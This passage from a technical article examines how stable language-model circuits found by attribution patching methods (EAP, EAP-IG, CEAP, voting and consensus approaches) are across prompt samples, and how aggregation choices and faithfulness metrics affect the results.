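| $R$, active on 1 prompt in 1,000 | 31.6 | 99,900 |
| $B$, whose scores cancel | infinite | no number is enough |

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that exact patching scores typically have a CV near 0.5, while EAP scores have a CV above 1. By this arithmetic, exact patching needs about 25 prompts and EAP more than 100. EAP still needs far less compute, with 300 passes for 100 prompts compared with about 800,000 for exact patching on 25.

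EAP's scores generally had a smaller mean and a smaller standard deviation than the exact scores, and their CV was higher only because the mean shrank proportionally more. Adding independent noise to the exact scores would have increased the standard deviation, so EAP's errors must partly offset the real differences between prompts. This would happen if EAP underestimated large effects.

A ranking of edges can be wrong even when each edge's score is accurate. Suppose two edges have true means of 1.00 and 0.95, and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 25 prompts, each estimated mean has a standard error of 0.1, twice the gap between the true means. If the edges' scores vary independently, ranking them correctly 97.5% of the time takes about 770 prompts. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, about 150 are enough. A circuit's boundary usually falls among thousands of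 edges with similar scores, so some edges will enter or leave the circuit whenever the prompts change.

Edges whose effects cancel across prompts are especially likely to swap ranks with other edges from one sample to the next. With 1,000 prompts, the signed mean of $B$ has a standard error of 0.13, so its absolute value averages about 0.1, the same as $R$'s true signed mean. Ranking by absolute value after averaging would therefore put $B$ above $R$ in some samples and below it in others. Someone comparing the resulting circuits might conclude that $B$ is noise.

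### Resampling, new datasets and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues tested how much whole circuits found with EAP-IG change when the prompts vary. They used IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than tasks on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They varied the prompts by drawing bootstrap samples from one dataset, generating new datasets, and paraphrasing the prompts. They measured the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits, and the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions.

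Their averages are not quite comparable, because they didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts. The last two columns leave that task out throughout:

| Change to the prompts | Overlap, as reported | Circuit error, as reported | Overlap without agreement | Circuit error without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
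| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size share 72% of their edges if their overlap is 0.561, and 88% if it is 0.79. Méloux and colleagues suggest 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. On average, bootstrap circuits fall well below this threshold and the others come close to it.

Resampling one dataset changes the circuits more than replacing it does, which is odd. In theory, the mean of a bootstrap sample varies around the dataset's mean about as much as the mean of a new dataset of the same size varies around the population mean. The circuits should therefore overlap by similar amounts in both cases.

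The likely explanation is that the prompts differed. For IOI and greater-than, the study used both a published dataset and a prompt generator. Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits had an error of 0.66 with bootstrap samples but 0.15 with new datasets, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. For subject–verb agreement, where all the prompts came from a generator, the errors were nearly the same (0.80 and 0.77), and the overlaps were closer too (0.66 and 0.80). The 0.561 figure probably reflects the particular dataset and its size as well as the instability of EAP-IG.

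The circuits were also very small. The search started with 30 edges and added more only until some path connected the input to the output. After pruning, most of the circuits the study lists have fewer than 35 edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, or 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small. In a circuit of seven edges, replacing one edge lowers the overlap to 0.75, below the suggested threshold. GPT-2 small's agreement circuit had only one edge and an overlap of 1.00, which raised the average.

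Changing the method as well as the prompts made the circuits vary much more. Across 330 circuits from GPT-2 small, 464 edges appeared at least once, but only 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The most common edge, from the eleventh MLP to the logits, appeared in 91.5%.

### Sum or median?

Méloux and colleagues also compared circuits found with different settings on the same data, including "sum" and "median" aggregation. Most rows in their tables differ in several settings at once, and only one pair differs only in aggregation. Both rows in that pair use EAP-IG on the inputs with ordinary patching, one with a sum and the other with a median.

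They report each circuit's overlap with a reference circuit, not with the other member of the pair. In six cases, however, one of the pair has an overlap of 1 with the reference, so the other's figure is also the overlap between the two:

| Model and task | Edges with sum | Edges with median | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
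| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 7 | 11 | 0.385 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 26 | 24 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 7 | 6 | 0.182 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 25 | 21 | 0.840 |

In the remaining case, greater-than in the instruction-tuned model, the circuit sizes imply that all 16 of the sum circuit's edges were in the reference circuit but only three of the median circuit's ten were. The two circuits therefore share at most three edges, an overlap of at most 0.13. Yet in all seven cases, the two circuits had the same error to two decimal places, so circuit error gives no reason to prefer either.

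It is unclear whether the study compares means with medians over prompts, because it defines aggregation only as how the multiple scores that contribute to an edge's importance are combined. These could be scores from different prompts or the hundreds of products, one for each dimension of the activation, that EAP normally adds up to get a single prompt's score. A median over dimensions would no longer estimate the effect of patching and would not help determine how to combine prompts.

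A median over prompts would work poorly on the four-edge model, because it would give $R$ a score of zero and $B$ a score of $+4$ or $-4$, depending on which sign was more common in the sample.

### Conductance-based EAP

Wu and colleagues try to make circuits more stable by improving the score itself. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), uses the same gradients as EAP-IG but weights them differently. Let the input move from corrupted to clean in $K$ equal steps, and let $z_u^k$ be the output of node $u$ after step $k$. The two scores for the edge from $u$ to $v$ are

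$$\hat{s}^{\,\mathrm{IG}}_e = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{(z_u^K - z_u^0)^\top}{K}\,\nabla_v M(x^k), \qquad \hat{s}^{\,\mathrm{cond}}_e = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (z_u^{k+1} - z_u^k)^\top\,\nabla_v M(x^k)$$

EAP-IG spreads the activation's total movement evenly over the steps, while CEAP uses the distance it moves at each step. The two methods give the same result if the activation moves at a constant rate. They differ if it moves a long way while the metric is flat, because EAP-IG then multiplies steep gradients from other steps by movement that did not affect the metric.

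Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation. When the output is a sum of separate branches, this property requires that if patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, the first gets the larger absolute score. Conductance satisfies this because its terms, each a slope multiplied by the movement along it, add up to the branch's total change, which is exactly the effect of patching it.

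Their counterexample for EAP-IG has two branches and an input that moves from 0 to 3 in three steps. The first branch's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, and the output's slope with respect to it is 1, 0 and 1. The second branch's activation changes by 1 at each step, and the output's slope with respect to it is always 1/3.

| Branch | True effect of patching | CEAP score | EAP-IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
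| First | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EAP-IG ranks the branches in the wrong order. (Wu and colleagues print its scores as 10/3 and 3, which omits a factor of 1/3 from both and doesn't affect the order.)

The guarantee covers only branches that add, not ones that interact. In the four-edge model, $B$ and $C$ move at a constant rate, so CEAP gives each a score of zero on every prompt, as EAP-IG does. The property is also not a reason to prefer any one aggregation rule, since Wu and colleagues point out that squared conductance scores preserve the order too.

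A stability test compared CEAP with EAP-IG on agreement, IOI and greater-than, using GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Each method was used to find a circuit for each of four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a dataset of about 10,000, and the overlap was computed for all six pairs of circuits. Templates were analysed separately because different templates had produced different circuits. CEAP's overlaps were higher than EAP-IG's or about the same. Both methods used 200 steps, so a coarse approximation of the path is unlikely to explain EAP-IG's lower stability.

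However, CEAP had no consistent advantage in faithfulness. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because both methods score edges along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. A circuit whose other edges are held at corrupted values doesn't follow that path, so better scores along it may not identify a better circuit.

### Dividing by a behaviour close to zero

Evaluating circuits on single prompts creates another kind of instability. Let $Q$ be the difference between the metric on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

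$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right| = \frac{|Q_{\text{model}} - Q_{\text{circuit}}|}{|Q_{\text{model}}|}$$

Unfaithfulness divides the circuit's error by $Q_{\text{model}}$, so the same error produces a much larger score on prompts where the corruption hardly changes the model's output. If the circuit misses the model's behaviour by 0.01, its unfaithfulness is 0.02 when $Q_{\text{model}}$ is 0.5, but 20 when $Q_{\text{model}}$ is 0.0005.

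On one agreement template in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit of about 826 edges for each prompt. Most of these circuits had low unfaithfulness, but one scored 20. That circuit came from a single prompt, so averaging over dissimilar prompts can't explain its score. Its unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 at a larger size. To smooth out such swings, Wu and colleagues also used a pessimistic version of the measure, which takes the worst value at the given size or any larger one.

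Prompts with a small $Q_{\text{model}}$ tended to have high unfaithfulness, even though the undivided gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on them. This supports the explanation that the division inflates the score. Wu and colleagues also describe a second effect, which they call selective contribution scaling. When the model responds strongly to a change of prompt, the most important edges account for most of the increase. When it responds weakly, the edge scores are spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size includes a smaller share of the total. The circuit really does capture a smaller proportion of the behaviour on those prompts, although there is little behaviour to capture.

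The averaging method can then change the score substantially. Suppose the full model's behaviour is 1.00 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and the circuit's is 0.95 and 0.11. Averaging the two unfaithfulness scores, 0.05 and 10, gives about 5. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the behaviours before dividing, which gives 0.05.

Adding the behaviours first lets opposite errors cancel. A third option is to divide the average absolute gap by the average size of the model's behaviour, which gives 0.15 here. This would also reveal the errors of the four-edge model's circuit without $C$, which have size 4 on every prompt but cancel when the behaviours are added. The average size of that model's behaviour is 2.1, so the circuit scores 1.9, where 0 would be perfect.

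### Noise in squared scores

If a score has random error with a mean of zero, the errors cancel in a signed mean. They don't cancel when squared:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s + \varepsilon)^2\big] = s^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

More prompts make the estimated mean square more precise, but it stays too high by the variance of the noise. The idle edge from earlier, whose gradient estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, has a mean square of 0.25 however large the dataset is. It therefore outranks $R$ if $R$ is active on one prompt in 1,000 and so has a mean square of only 0.1.

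Two independent estimates of the same effect solve this. Their errors are unrelated, so the expected value of their product is $s^2$, with no noise term. Multiplying the estimates is equivalent to squaring their average and subtracting the noise that remains in it:

$$\hat{s}_1\hat{s}_2 = \left(\frac{\hat{s}_1 + \hat{s}_2}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2}{2}\right)^2$$

With $m$ repeats, the estimate is the square of their average minus their sample variance divided by $m$. For the idle edge, the mean product over 1,000 prompts would be zero, with a standard error of 0.008. Some products will be negative, but they have to stay in the average because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

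Independent repeats are hard to find. Running EAP again on the same pair of prompts gives the same number, so the product would just be the square of that number. Sampling the points along EAP-IG's path at random would make the error from using few steps independent across runs, but not the error that remains with infinitely many steps. Paraphrases would vary more of the error, but they only count as repeats if the edge has the same effect on each one. Otherwise, the subtraction removes real differences as well as noise.

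Approximation errors may not behave like independent noise. In GPT-2 small, EAP generally underestimated both the mean and the standard deviation. The mean square is the squared mean plus the variance, so EAP's mean-square scores are also generally too low, and subtracting a noise term would lower them further. Before correcting the scores, a researcher could patch a few hundred edges exactly and check the direction of the bias.

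### Counting votes instead of averaging scores

Another way to combine prompts is to find a circuit for each one and keep the components that recur. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, each prompt's circuit is the highest-scoring 10% of components, and the task's circuit contains every component that appears in at least half of them. For each of six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, the study used 1,000 prompts to find the circuits and 200 others to test them. It scored components with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to conserve attribution from layer to layer.

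Voting is even more likely than averaging to miss rare behaviour. If $R$ is active on 1% of prompts, it gets 1% of the votes, however large its effect.

The study measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. It measured specificity by comparing the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit with the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

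| Units | Method | Median consistency | Extra drop from a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but varied greatly between prompts. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which an auxiliary network extracts from activations, resembled the neuron circuits in the one model where they were tested.

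Neurons' low consistency doesn't mean that 1,000 prompts were too few. If a neuron appears in 30% of circuits, the standard error of that percentage is only 1.4 points, so a new sample would almost certainly leave the neuron below the 50% threshold. The task's circuit can therefore be stable under resampling even though it covers only 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. The 4% reflects how scores vary between prompts, so more prompts would not raise it.

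Votes can also come from different settings rather than different prompts. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes a single prompt's attribution graph with several thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive every time. In the main example, three settings kept 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. The consensus was the 625-edge graph, so voting gave the same result as using the strictest setting alone. With 25 settings, the consensus shrank to 180 edges.

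Parekh tested the consensus on 20 prompts by setting half of the model's activations to zero and then restoring some of them. Restoring activations at the consensus positions raised the right answer's logit by 19.4 on average, versus 1.6 for matched positions elsewhere. When activations were replaced with values from other prompts instead, the gains were 7.3 and 0.4, and the consensus did better on only 13 of the 20 prompts. These tests suggest that the positions matter, but they don't compare the consensus with an ordinary pruned graph. Edges that survived only some of the three settings carried 45% of the total influence, so discarding them as noise would be a mistake.

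Parekh calls the method bagging, a term that usually means combining results from bootstrap samples. Ordinary bagging wouldn't improve a signed mean, because the average over many bootstrap samples converges to the mean of the original dataset. Resampling is more useful for showing how often each edge is included in the circuit, or whether its score keeps the same sign, as in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*.

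In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use 100 examples per task, with five paraphrases each, and need no corrupted prompts to find a circuit. To reduce the effect of wording, they average the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights over each example's paraphrases before computing any scores. If the effects of wording are random and independent, this reduces their standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2.

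They then use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the gradients of each layer's attention or MLP weights vary across examples. A unit's score is its share of those directions multiplied by a measure of how well the examples' gradients line up within the layer. The decomposition treats a gradient and its negative alike, as squaring does, but the second factor, like a signed average, is close to zero if gradients on different prompts point in opposite directions. A layer that works like $B$ could therefore still be missed.

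On six tasks in GPT-2 small, this method ranked attention heads about as well as EAP and its variants. Its top ten heads for IOI were all from the published circuit, as were EAP-IG's. Rankings based only on the gradients' size or only on their direction did worse. The method is meant to give consistent rankings, but Zhang and colleagues' main experiments measure how quickly the behaviour disappears as the top heads are patched, not how much the ranking changes with new prompts.

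### Stable circuits can be wrong

A method that returned the same circuit for every task would have perfect overlap, so Wu and colleagues also check that CEAP's circuits are faithful. A similar problem occurred when Méloux and colleagues replaced patching with random noise on the token embeddings. Noise amplitudes above 0.5 produced circuits that were more stable but performed poorly.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, component circuits for a logic task were consistent, but removing them did little more damage than removing random components. In the same study, the consistency of OLMo-2-1B's circuits was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. The model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, so the early consistency probably did not come from skill at the tasks.

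Two methods can also each find stable circuits that disagree with each other. The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the level of heads and MLPs, while the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks averaged 0.56.

Circuits that change from one prompt sample to another aren't necessarily wrong, since the search may keep a different edge of a redundant pair each time. It helps to repeat the whole search on, say, five new sets of prompts and test each circuit on all five. If the circuits differ but each works on every set, the edges that differ are probably interchangeable or unimportant. If the circuits agree but fail on new prompts, the method has a systematic error that a larger dataset won't correct.
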